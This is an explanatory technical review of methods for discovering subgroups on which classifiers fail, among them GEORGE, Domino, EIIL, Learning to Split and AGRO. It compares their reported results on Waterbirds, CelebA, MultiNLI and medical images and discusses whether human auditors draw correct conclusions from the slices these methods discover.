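GEORGE was tested on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. In one, the task is to classify handwritten digits by whether they are below five, and 95% of the eights were removed to make them a rare subgroup. The other, ISIC, contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Its difficult subgroup is benign lesions that doctors could identify only with a biopsy. The first three columns of figures are for the ordinary classifier, and ISIC's figures are AUROC.

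| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | True worst group | True worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| ISIC | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% | 53.7% |

On every dataset, performance on the worst cluster was a better estimate of worst-group performance than overall performance was. The estimate was within two points on the digits and the skin lesions. It was 13.5 points too high on Waterbirds and 16.4 points too high on CelebA, but still low enough to show a serious problem that the overall accuracy hid.

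The clusters on those two datasets mixed different groups. On CelebA, one cluster captured about 88% of the blond men in the training data, but blond men made up only about 14% of that cluster. GEORGE had reduced each image to a single number, its position relative to the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially picks out the images that the first classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. Such a partition concentrates errors without separating their causes, like Split 2 in the example of the 100 errors. Training with these clusters still raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points on each dataset, but on CelebA, training with the true groups reached 89.3%.

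On skin lesions, by contrast, GEORGE found a recognisable subgroup, but retraining did not improve the classifier's performance on it. In 70% of runs, GEORGE produced a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other benign cluster. Nobody had defined this subgroup beforehand, and the researchers recognised it only when they examined the clusters. They suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify, in which case identifying the group would not be enough to fix the errors.

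### Domino

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the classifier's representation with one shared by images and text. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and phrases similar embeddings. For chest X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers trained similar networks on the accompanying medical reports.

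Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example comes from one of several hidden slices. Each slice *S* has its own typical region of embeddings *z*, its own proportions of true labels *y*, and its own proportions of predictions *ŷ*. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

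The exponent *γ* sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embedding. Suppose two slices contain the same proportion of cars, but the classifier answers "no car" for 90% of the images in the first and 10% in the second. With *γ* at 1, a "no car" answer favours the first slice by a factor of 9. With *γ* at 10, the value in the experiments, the factor is 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion, and the embedding must favour the second slice by an even larger factor to outweigh it. A high *γ* therefore yields slices with more errors, but they may be less coherent. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that simply adding the loss to the embedding as one more number often missed the failures, probably because the loss had little effect among so many other numbers.

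The model fits 25 slices, and Domino returns those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. Because the model takes labels and predictions as separate inputs, false positives and false negatives tend to fall into different slices, even when their losses are the same.

Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. The phrase therefore describes how the slice differs from that class, but it must come from a preset list. For one set of photographs, the list contained the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of".

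In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues applied the method to a standard image classifier used as a car detector. The detector made 155 errors on 50,000 images. The slices included race cars, vintage trucks and photographs taken inside cars, but the images in another slice seemed to have nothing in common.

### 1,235 planted failures

Examples like these cannot show how much a method misses. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* explains that people usually don't know every slice on which a real model does badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore altered existing datasets to make models fail on a chosen slice, trained a model on each dataset, and kept the cases in which the model did clearly worse on that slice. This gave 1,235 settings, of which 984 used everyday images, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used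 brain recordings.

They planted three kinds of slice. In 202 settings, they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In 327, they mislabeled 1% to 30% of a subclass. In the remaining 706, they selected data in which the label was correlated with an unrelated attribute. In one example, they chose 30,000 photographs of celebrities in which people with glasses usually wore a necktie, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly rejected 99.1% of the people without a necktie, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino succeeded here, and the ten images it ranked highest in one of its slices all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

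Over all settings, Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday images, its first suggested phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice. These were the best results at the time, but newer methods have since surpassed them. The mixture model's advantage came mainly from the rare and mislabelled subclasses. On correlations in everyday images, it did worse than a much cruder baseline that sorted examples by true label and predicted label. When a model relies heavily on a misleading feature, an auditor may need only a list of its false positives.

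The 36% is an average that depends on the benchmark's mix of planted slices, more than half of which are correlations. Nobody knows the mix in practice, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of failures Domino would find in a real model. Every planted slice also corresponds to an attribute or subclass that somebody had already named, and a network trained on captions is likely to represent such features well. It may not represent a scanner's noise pattern or an unusual turn of phrase, so the recovery rate for failures like those could be much lower.

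The scoring also favours the method by counting a planted slice as found if any returned slice matches it. The planted slice is known in the benchmark, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to examine every returned slice.

The score can also be too harsh. A trained model may do badly on a second coherent group that nobody planted, and a method that finds this group instead gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues recognised this problem and also built simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were random. Domino often recovered more slices from these models, though the simulated failures were probably also more severe.

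Even if the figure did carry over, an unsuccessful search would be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one hidden failure, and Domino would find it 36% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5} \approx 0.39$$

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. They leave it to future user studies to establish when the descriptions help people act on a failure.

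### Same cause or close neighbours

Both methods rest on an assumption that similar inputs fail for similar reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, defined coherence by the reasons instead. In their definition, errors belong together if the same training examples contributed to them. The influence of a training example on a test example is the estimated change in the test example's loss if one removed the training example and trained again. Wang and colleagues estimate it as

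$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where *z′* is the training example, *z* is the test example, each gradient ∇*L* gives the change in that example's loss as the model's weights change, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A full list of influences would be as long as the training set, so they compress it to about 100 numbers per test example and apply k-means to these influence embeddings.

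The effect is easiest to see when only the last layer counts. The similarity of two examples then depends mainly on

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \times x^{\top}x'$$

where *x* is the last-layer representation, *y* is the true label and *p* is the predicted probability of each class. The first factor compares the errors. With two classes, if the model gives the correct answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 on two examples of the same class, this factor is 1.44. It is only 0.09 if the second example has a probability of 0.95, and −1.62 if the two examples are equally bad errors in opposite directions, both with a probability of 0.1. Errors in the same direction therefore attract each other without any setting like *γ*. The second factor is the similarity of the representations, so the definition does not escape the embedding entirely. Including gradients from earlier layers brings in more information.

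Among the errors of a classifier with 1,000 categories, the method found a slice made up mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks, which no search for similar-looking images would have grouped together. The training images that most increased the loss on this slice all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. The slice is a plausible failure type, although its members belong to unrelated categories. The researchers still had to infer the role of the clock hand by looking at the images.

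In their planted test, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age group and left the test images unmarked. The worst slice contained test images of that age group, and about 80% of the most harmful training images carried the mark. But every training image in the age group had the mark, so this count cannot separate the effect of the mark from that of the age group.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues instead defined coherence by closeness alone. Their measure, manifold compactness, is the count of nearest-neighbour links described earlier, averaged over the members of the slice. The idea is that data lie on a curved surface in the embedding space, and that short steps between neighbours follow this surface better than straight-line distances do. On CelebA, compactness rose every time they narrowed a group, for instance from blond people to blond men, while variance,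 which should have fallen, sometimes increased.

Maximising loss and compactness together produced slices that are easy to recognise. All the sampled images from one slice of blond people showed men, and the model's accuracy on that slice was 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for blond people overall. For a pedestrian detector, the slice consisted of night scenes. For a chest X-ray classifier, one slice contained ill patients X-rayed from the front, and accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for all ill patients. The viewing angle describes this slice but does not explain why the model missed the illness.

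Both papers report higher precision at ten than Domino on the planted failures. The table gives their results for everyday images.

| Planted slice | Domino, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Influence embeddings | Domino, as tested by Yu and colleagues | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Correlation | 45% | 55% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong labels | 60% | 67% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

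Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two papers, so the table does not show which newer method is better. It also does not show which definition suits an auditor. A slice of snakes and clocks would probably score poorly on compactness in an embedding that separates the two, while a compact slice can contain errors with several causes. Influence embeddings are closer than compactness to the definition of a failure type, but compactness is closer to coherence.

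### Groups that the embedding does not separate

All these methods can find only groups that the chosen embedding already separates to some extent. If two kinds of image have the same distribution of embeddings, and the model makes the same predictions on both, every cluster will contain them in the same proportions, whichever clustering algorithm is used.

The choice of embedding had large effects. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced their classifier's representation of CelebA with one from BiT, an image network trained on far more data, the purity of the cluster of blond men rose from about 14% to 93%. Retraining then brought worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with the true groups. On the digits, however, BiT never put the rare eights in a cluster of their own, although the classifier's own representation usually did. Similarly, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that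 for everyday images, the classifier's own representation gave precision about 15 points lower than CLIP or BiT overall, but the difference was much smaller for failures due to correlations. A model that relies on a misleading feature has to represent that feature, but it may barely represent a subclass it has rarely seen.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that a classifier's embedding can conceal the irregularities that make the classifier fail. Training teaches a network to ignore variations such as sharpness and sensor noise, so these may leave little trace in the embedding even when they affect the prediction. This is compatible with the argument that an accuracy gap must show up in the embedding. Suppose that noise makes a diseased lung look healthy to the network. The image then moves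 toward the healthy ones in the embedding, as that argument requires, but it may land beside diseased lungs that look healthy for some other reason. The embedding then shows that these images are at risk without separating the causes.

Halimi and colleagues therefore clustered the X-rays by how much of each image's signal lies at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail, instead of using the classifier's embedding. For fluid around the lungs in one hospital's images, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.645 on the worst slice. When they divided the same images by age, sex or direction of the X-ray, its AUROC was at least 0.824 in every group.

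That slice appears to be a pool of all images in clusters with fewer than ten members, because its score equals the one the study reports for that pool. These images need not resemble one another. Across nine combinations of disease and hospital, the classifier did worse than average on the pool in seven and better in two. An unusual frequency profile can therefore warn of an unreliable prediction, but it does not identify a single type of failure. The study also did not directly compare its clusters with clusters from the classifier's embedding, so it is unclear how many of these errors GEORGE or Domino would have missed.

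Trying several embeddings would widen the search, but an auditor then needs a way to choose among the results. The silhouette score is unreliable for this. It was lower for BiT than for the classifier's own representation on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT's clusters were much better. Sohoni and colleagues suggest choosing with a small validation set with known subgroups, but this requires the kind of labels that clustering was supposed to replace, and it can only test for subgroups that someone has already thought of.

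## Training a second model to find the groups a classifier gets wrong

Clustering looks for structure in errors that a classifier has already made. Another family of methods trains a second model to divide the data into groups and rewards it when the classifier does badly on them. When experts compete, by contrast, training lowers the loss, and the router learns nothing from inputs that every expert gets equally wrong. A model rewarded for high loss can group those inputs together. It is then hard to tell whether a group reflects a bias, because high loss can have other causes.

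Three methods from 2020 to 2022 established the approach that later methods follow. Newer methods get better results, but these three show most clearly what a partition trained to expose failure contains.

### EIIL

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL) starts from a frozen reference model trained in the ordinary way. Suppose this model gives a set of bird photographs the same score. If the score reflects the birds themselves, the share of landbirds among those photographs should be about the same in every place. If it reflects the background, the share can differ between places, which researchers call "environments". EIIL has no information about real environments, so it searches for two artificial ones that differ as much as possible in the share of landbirds among photographs with the same score.

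Each example *i* has a probability *q* of belonging to environment *e*, and EIIL chooses these probabilities to maximise

$$\left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_i q_i(e)\; l\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the reference model's output, *l* is the loss, *N* is the number of examples and *w* is a multiplier on the output. The gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the model became slightly more confident. It is zero when the model's confidence is right for that environment.

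A model that uses only the background might assign 95% probability to the bird that usually appears there and be right 95% of the time. Increasing *w* would then lower the loss at a rate of 0.15 for an image with the usual background and raise it at a rate of 2.80 for an image with an unusual background. The usual images are 19 times as common, so the two effects cancel over the whole dataset and roughly cancel in any random half. They no longer cancel when one environment contains all the usual images and the other contains all the unusual ones. The paper proves that this split violates the invariance principle as much as possible when the reference model relies only on the misleading feature.

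On Waterbirds, EIIL came close to that split. One environment consisted mostly of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the other mostly of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The two groups in the second environment have different labels and backgrounds, but a model that relies on the background fails on both for the same reason. GEORGE would have kept them apart because it clusters each class separately, so EIIL's partition matched the failure type more closely here. Training on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when training on the true groups.

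That gain depended on using validation data with group labels to choose the settings. When Bao and Barzilay chose the settings without group labels in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), they got 64.5%, no better than an ordinary model's 64.8%.

The partition also depends on what the reference model has learned. In one experiment, models classified coloured digits as below five or not. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so that colour predicted the recorded label better than shape did. An ordinary model learned colour and scored 13.8% on test images where the link between colour and label was reversed. EIIL scored 68.4%, where a perfect model would score 75%. But when the researchers flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape was the better cue, the ordinary model used it, and EIIL failed. By the logic of the bird example, the split should then fall between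 correct and flipped labels, and training for invariance would make the model rely less on shape. EIIL can find where the reference model's main cue stops working, but it can't determine whether that cue is the wrong one.

The method became much simpler on large datasets. To divide 269,038 online comments from the CivilComments dataset, which a model had to classify as toxic or not, the researchers used a faster version that sorts examples of similar confidence by their labels. It put the comments the reference model got right in one environment and those it got wrong in the other.

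Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, measured how well EIIL separates known groups. Within each class, they compared the minority group's share of one EIIL environment with its share of the other. On datasets with strong spurious correlations, the difference averaged 28.7 percentage points, and the environments were good enough to replace group labels when choosing among retrained models. The difference was only 0.8 points for the minority class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the three classes of MultiNLI. They explain that an attribute that doesn't predict the label has little effect on the model's final layers, and EIIL uses only those layers.

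### Learning to Split

Bao and Barzilay's method uses two networks to divide a dataset into a training split and a testing split, so that a model trained on the first fails on the second. The Splitter takes each example with its label and outputs the probability that the example belongs in the training split. The Predictor then trains on two thirds of the training split, using the remaining third to decide when to stop before it memorises the data, and classifies the testing split. Next, the Splitter learns to predict which testing examples the Predictor classified correctly. This moves the kinds of examples the Predictor handles well into the training split and leaves the kinds it gets wrong in the testing split. Each round starts with a fresh Predictor, and the process usually converges within 50 rounds.

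A trained Splitter can identify difficult examples that happened to be in the training split, send similar examples to the same side, and sort new data. Putting one Predictor's errors directly into the testing split would not do this.

Without further limits, the Splitter could succeed in ways that have nothing to do with bias. It could leave so few examples in the training split that the Predictor has too little to learn from. It could also put all the positive examples in the training split and all the negative ones in the testing split, so that the Predictor learns to answer "positive" every time. The method adds a penalty against each:

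$$\Omega_1 = D_{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(0.75)\big)$$

$$\Omega_2 = D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid z{=}1)\,\|\,P(y)\big) + D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid z{=}0)\,\|\,P(y)\big)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and *z* is 1 for an example in the training split. The first penalty is zero when three quarters of the data are in the training split. The second is zero when both splits have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

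The size penalty affects how the Splitter groups examples, much as load balancing affects how a router does. Bao and Barzilay applied their method to the combined training and validation images of Waterbirds, about 14% of which show a bird on the wrong background. If the testing split holds a quarter of the images, such birds can make up at most 56% of it, even if the Splitter finds every one. The rest of the split must be images of birds on the matching background.

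On MultiNLI, the Predictor's accuracy fell from 79.4% with a random split to 27.8% with the learned one, below the roughly one-third expected from guessing. The Predictor reached 93.6% on the training side, so it had learned a rule that worked there but often gave the wrong answer on the other side.

The learned split partly matches the known bias. On the training side, most sentence pairs with a negation word were contradictions, whereas on the testing side most were implications or neutral. But negation can explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy. Of the 206,175 training examples, about 3,500 have a negation word and a label other than contradiction. If all of them were in a testing split of the intended size, they would make up 7% of it. Getting every one wrong would lower accuracy by about seven points, but accuracy fell by nearly 52. The study does not identify the other causes.

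The Splitter produced a similar result on chemical compounds, where the task was to predict whether a compound activates the androgen receptor. It put 58% of the active compounds in the training split, but only 17% of those that were also active in a second toxicity test, ATAD5, even though it had no access to that test's results. This suggests that a model trained on the other compounds performs badly on this subgroup. The cause could be a misleading cue, or these compounds could act on the receptor in a different way.

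The splits were still useful for training. Bao and Barzilay combined each split with the class labels to form groups, then minimised the loss on the worst group, without using group labels at any stage.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8% | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| Groups from the learned split | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| True groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

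If every samoyed in a dataset stands on grass and every polar bear on snow, no division of the images will show that a model relies on the background, because no image breaks the pattern. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for a statistical model of the problem. When the environments differ too little, it is impossible to recover the features that predict the label in all of them.

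### AGRO

Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, train the classifier and the model that forms the groups against each other. The second model, called the grouper, gives every training example a probability of belonging to each of several groups. If *L* is the loss of group *g*, *θ* the classifier's weights and *φ* the grouper's, the objective is roughly

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\phi}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta, \phi)$$

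The classifier is trained to lower its loss on the worst group, while the grouper is trained to find groups that raise that loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. Paranjape and colleagues trained a weak classifier, trained the grouper against it once, and then trained the final classifier on the resulting groups. They stopped there because further rounds took a lot of computation and brought no improvement.

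The grouper takes as input the example's label, two embeddings and a set of predicted probabilities. One embedding comes from a general-purpose network and the other from the same network after training on the task. To get realistic errors on the training data, the researchers divided it into folds and predicted each fold with a classifier trained on the other folds.

A grouper with random starting weights puts every example in the same group. A group's loss is the sum of its members' losses, so the grouper can make the worst group's loss as large as possible by putting every example in one group. Minimising that group's loss is then the same as ordinary training on the whole dataset. To avoid this, Paranjape and colleagues first trained the grouper to reproduce Domino's clusters, which already have uneven error rates.

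The adversarial step improved on those clusters. Using Domino's clusters directly as groups gave 76.8% accuracy on MultiNLI's negation group, while AGRO with the same features reached 79.2%. On waterbirds on land, accuracy was 77.4% with Domino's clusters and 94.7% with AGRO. Domino's clusters did worse there than ordinary training without groups, which reached 90.2%.

The main comparison also included Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. The table gives accuracy on known groups.

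| Group | Ordinary training | JTT | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 39.6% | 75.8% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 69.2% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 90.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Negation (MultiNLI) | 75.8% | 71.9% | 54.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Toxic comments that mention Black people | 58.3% | 40.7% | 52.8% | 88.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
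| Toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people | 53.1% | 43.6% | 64.2% | 78.4% | 66.2% | 83.8% |

Of the methods that don't use known groups, only AGRO improves on ordinary training in every row, but it is not always the best. On blond men, retraining on errors did better. On toxic comments, the best result is in the column labelled EIIL, but on every dataset in the table except Waterbirds, that column used the class labels as groups because the real method was too slow. Toxic comments are rare in this dataset, so making them a separate group increases their weight regardless of whom they mention. Dividing the data by class label, which discovers no hidden groups, beat AGRO in both rows, and in one of them it also beat training with the known groups.

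The comparison also depends on how the researchers chose the final models, which they did without group labels for every method except the one with known groups. When they used the negation group to choose models on MultiNLI, GEORGE's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 76.0%, while AGRO's stayed the same. However, they also report using known worst-group accuracy to tune the share of the data that AGRO emphasises, so AGRO relied partly on group labels too.

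### People judging AGRO's groups

Paranjape and colleagues tested the coherence of the groups with ten graduate students. They had AGRO produce many small groups, each with fewer than 100 examples, and took the five with the highest error rates from each of three datasets (MultiNLI, CelebA and a collection of film reviews). For each of these 15 groups, an annotator saw a few members and two more examples, and had to pick which of the two came from the same group. The annotators were right 70.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.78, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

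The study collected 45 answers, three for each of 15 slices. The annotators nearly always agreed, so the three answers for a slice provide little more information than one, and the result is closer to 10 or 11 correct answers out of 15. Someone guessing would get at least 10 right 15% of the time and at least 11 right 6% of the time. When annotators were wrong about a slice, they were usually all wrong, because they saw a common feature that was not the one defining the slice.

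The annotators may have succeeded partly because they saw the model's prediction for every example. In the groups shown in the paper, all the members have the same prediction. If the outsider's prediction was different, an annotator could have picked out the outsider from that alone.

Several of the patterns are nonetheless easy to recognise. In one MultiNLI group, the second sentence contained a word such as "only", "all" or "solely", and the model answered "neutral". In another, the two sentences contained antonyms, and the model answered "contradiction" even when the sentences were compatible. In a third, the two sentences contained different numbers. In the celebrity photos, the model tended to answer "not blond" for people with hats, sunglasses or short hair. Some film reviews that the model classified as positive began with praise and ended with criticism.

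The annotators also edited their chosen example in a way they thought would change the model's answer, for instance by replacing "after" with "before". This resembles an intervention on the feature that defines the group. But nobody checked the edits while the annotators were working, and the paper gives examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often antonyms or words like "only" caused the errors.

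### Wrong labels and hard examples

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out that a large loss can come either from examples without the misleading cue or from examples with wrong labels. Even a small share of wrong labels can dominate the errors, so poor generalisation to a group doesn't by itself show that the model is biased against it.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for the share of minority examples among a model's errors, where a minority example is one whose misleading feature does not match its label:

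$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Here *ρ* is the share of the data in which the feature matches the label, and *ε* is how often the model goes against the feature. If *ρ* is 0.95 and *ε* is 0.02, minority examples are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random and the model still follows the feature 98% of the time, the minority share of the apparent errors drops to 29%. Mislabelled images make up 60% of the apparent errors, so a method that looks for errors would mostly find wrong labels.

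Bao and Barzilay confirmed this for their own method by giving random wrong labels to some images of handwritten digits. When 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, more than 99% of the mislabelled images ended up in the testing split. They suggest using the Splitter to detect wrong labels, and warn that improving accuracy on such a split would force a model to memorise the errors. AGRO's results include a real example from CelebA. With 500 groups, one contained photographs of a celebrity with ginger hair whom the dataset labels as blond. The model's correct answer, "not blond", was counted as an error.

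Wrong labels also interfere with the repair, even when the groups are correct. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the training labels and then minimised the loss on the worst of the true groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA.

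Some examples are hard regardless of their group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that flags training examples to which a trained model responds unstably. On Waterbirds it flagged 462 images, including 70.4% of the birds on the wrong background. But 293 of the 462 showed birds on their usual background, so the method must have flagged those for another reason. Rebalancing the training data with the method's groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

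Accuracy can also fall sharply without a bias. *Splytters* (2026) presents a software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset, some of which put outliers and other atypical examples in the test set. These splits lowered text classification accuracy by up to 36.1 percentage points, and the hardest split varied by dataset. With so many to choose from, anyone can find a split that makes a model look bad, so the paper recommends always reporting the result on a random split as well.

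An auditor can often distinguish the three explanations by checking individual examples. If the recorded label is wrong, a person who examines the example will usually notice. If the label is right, the auditor can change the suspected cue and see whether the model's answer becomes correct. If it doesn't, the example may be hard for another reason. None of the three methods includes this check, although AGRO's editing task came close.

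### Methods from 2026

Jo and colleagues avoid the problem of wrong labels by using embeddings instead of the loss to find important examples. They start from a small validation set with known groups and correct labels. A training example gets a high weight if its embedding is close to those of minority examples with the same label, such as waterbirds on land. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike those examples, so it gets a low weight. With 30% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. But the method can only correct biases whose groups are already labelled, so it cannot discover new ones.

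Garg and colleagues also use errors as the signal, but they build the partition into the classifier. Their network first learns one output for each class. They then split each output into an "easy" one for training examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" one for those it got wrong, and train the network to predict these finer categories. For a new image, the strongest output gives both the predicted class and the group, without needing the true label. The researchers contrast this with an ordinary mixture of experts, which routes inputs to improve its predictions and, they argue, therefore relies on the same misleading cues.

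The hard outputs received 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men. Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE. Heat maps suggest that the easy outputs respond to the background and the hard outputs to the bird, although the paper shows only five images for each output.

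The hard output for blond hair may still consist mainly of women, as GEORGE's cluster of blond men did. The easy output kept 74.2% of the blond women, but the training data contains over 16 times as many blond women as blond men. If the remaining women all went to the hard output, it would hold about 5,900 women and 1,000 men. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a small rate of misrouting can have this effect in very unbalanced data. They add that the method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn, because the network then makes few errors on it. The routing depends only on whether the prediction matches the recorded label, so mislabelled images that the network classifies correctly also go to the hard outputs.

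## Whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices

A slice is useful only if someone can draw a correct conclusion about the model from it. Suppose an algorithm returns 20 photographs in which a driving system missed the stop sign, and an engineer concludes that the system fails in snow. The company then collects snowy photographs or delays its launch in cold regions. If the system does just as well in snow as elsewhere, the company has wasted its effort and left the real fault unfixed.

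Most studies of slice discovery only measured error rates or asked whether the members of a slice looked alike, as in the test of AGRO's groups with graduate students. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the conclusions people drew from slices were true.

### Sixty slices and 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues trained an image classifier on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs containing 91 kinds of object, without planting any failures. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and for each one used only photographs that contained it, so every error was a failure to detect the object. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from a method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the classifier's errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

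*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot. Domino clusters CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's own representation of each image to two dimensions and adds the classifier's confidence as a third. It then fits a mixture of clusters and ranks them by error rate times number of errors. In tests on artificial images with planted failures, PlaneSpot found 88% of the failures and Domino found 64%. On COCO photographs, they found 48% and 38%, even with a more lenient criterion. Many misses occurred because a method merged several failures into one slice.

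Fifteen computer science students took part in the human study. Each saw 12 slices, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the 20 most typical images, with errors outlined in red, and the classifier's accuracy on those images and on all images of the object. They then described a group of images on which they thought the classifier did worse, and marked the images that matched their description. The study collected 180 descriptions, three for each slice.

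In a pilot, participants often combined two groups in one answer, for example by naming both giraffes in silhouette and giraffes beside a striped animal. The final instructions allowed only one group, because slice discovery methods assume that each slice contains a single group. Participants could therefore describe only one failure if a slice had merged two.

To score a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the text. They looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that really matched. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the rest. A description counted as correct if

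$$\text{accuracy on typical images} - \text{accuracy on matching images} > 0.20$$

The typical images were the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to the object's name. CLIP tends to retrieve clear views, which are easier to classify. The classifier detected broccoli in 88% of the typical images but only 58% of all broccoli images. Using CLIP for both samples was meant to cancel this bias.

### Correctness, coherence and agreement

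Participants were right about Domino's slices nearly three quarters of the time, and about PlaneSpot's only half the time. The table also gives results for two alternative scoring methods. One compares the matching images with all images of the object. The other does the same, but ranks images by whether they fit the description better than the object's name alone.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
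|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Correct, compared with all images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Correct, with the alternative ranking | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Only Domino was reliably better than the baseline under the main scoring method. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on planted failures, but that advantage did not carry over to people's conclusions. The three methods ranked in the same order under every scoring method, but the percentages changed a great deal, so 73% is only a rough estimate of how often Domino's users are right.

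The individual verdicts are also noisy. If the classifier detects 70% of objects in both samples, the measured gap has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 40 matching images and 13 with 15. The researchers appear to have drawn the matching images from the pool the algorithms had searched, so a sample could include images the participant had already seen. Domino forms its slices with CLIP, so scoring with CLIP may have favoured it.

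A slice's coherence did not predict whether its description was correct. Among descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. With about 85 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as roughly 0.3, but even that would be too weak for an auditor to use in deciding which slices to trust.

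People also interpret the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, such as one where they all wrote that the classifier missed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and a pair of descriptions counted as equivalent if either annotator thought so. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way, so requiring both annotators to agree would have shown even less agreement among participants.

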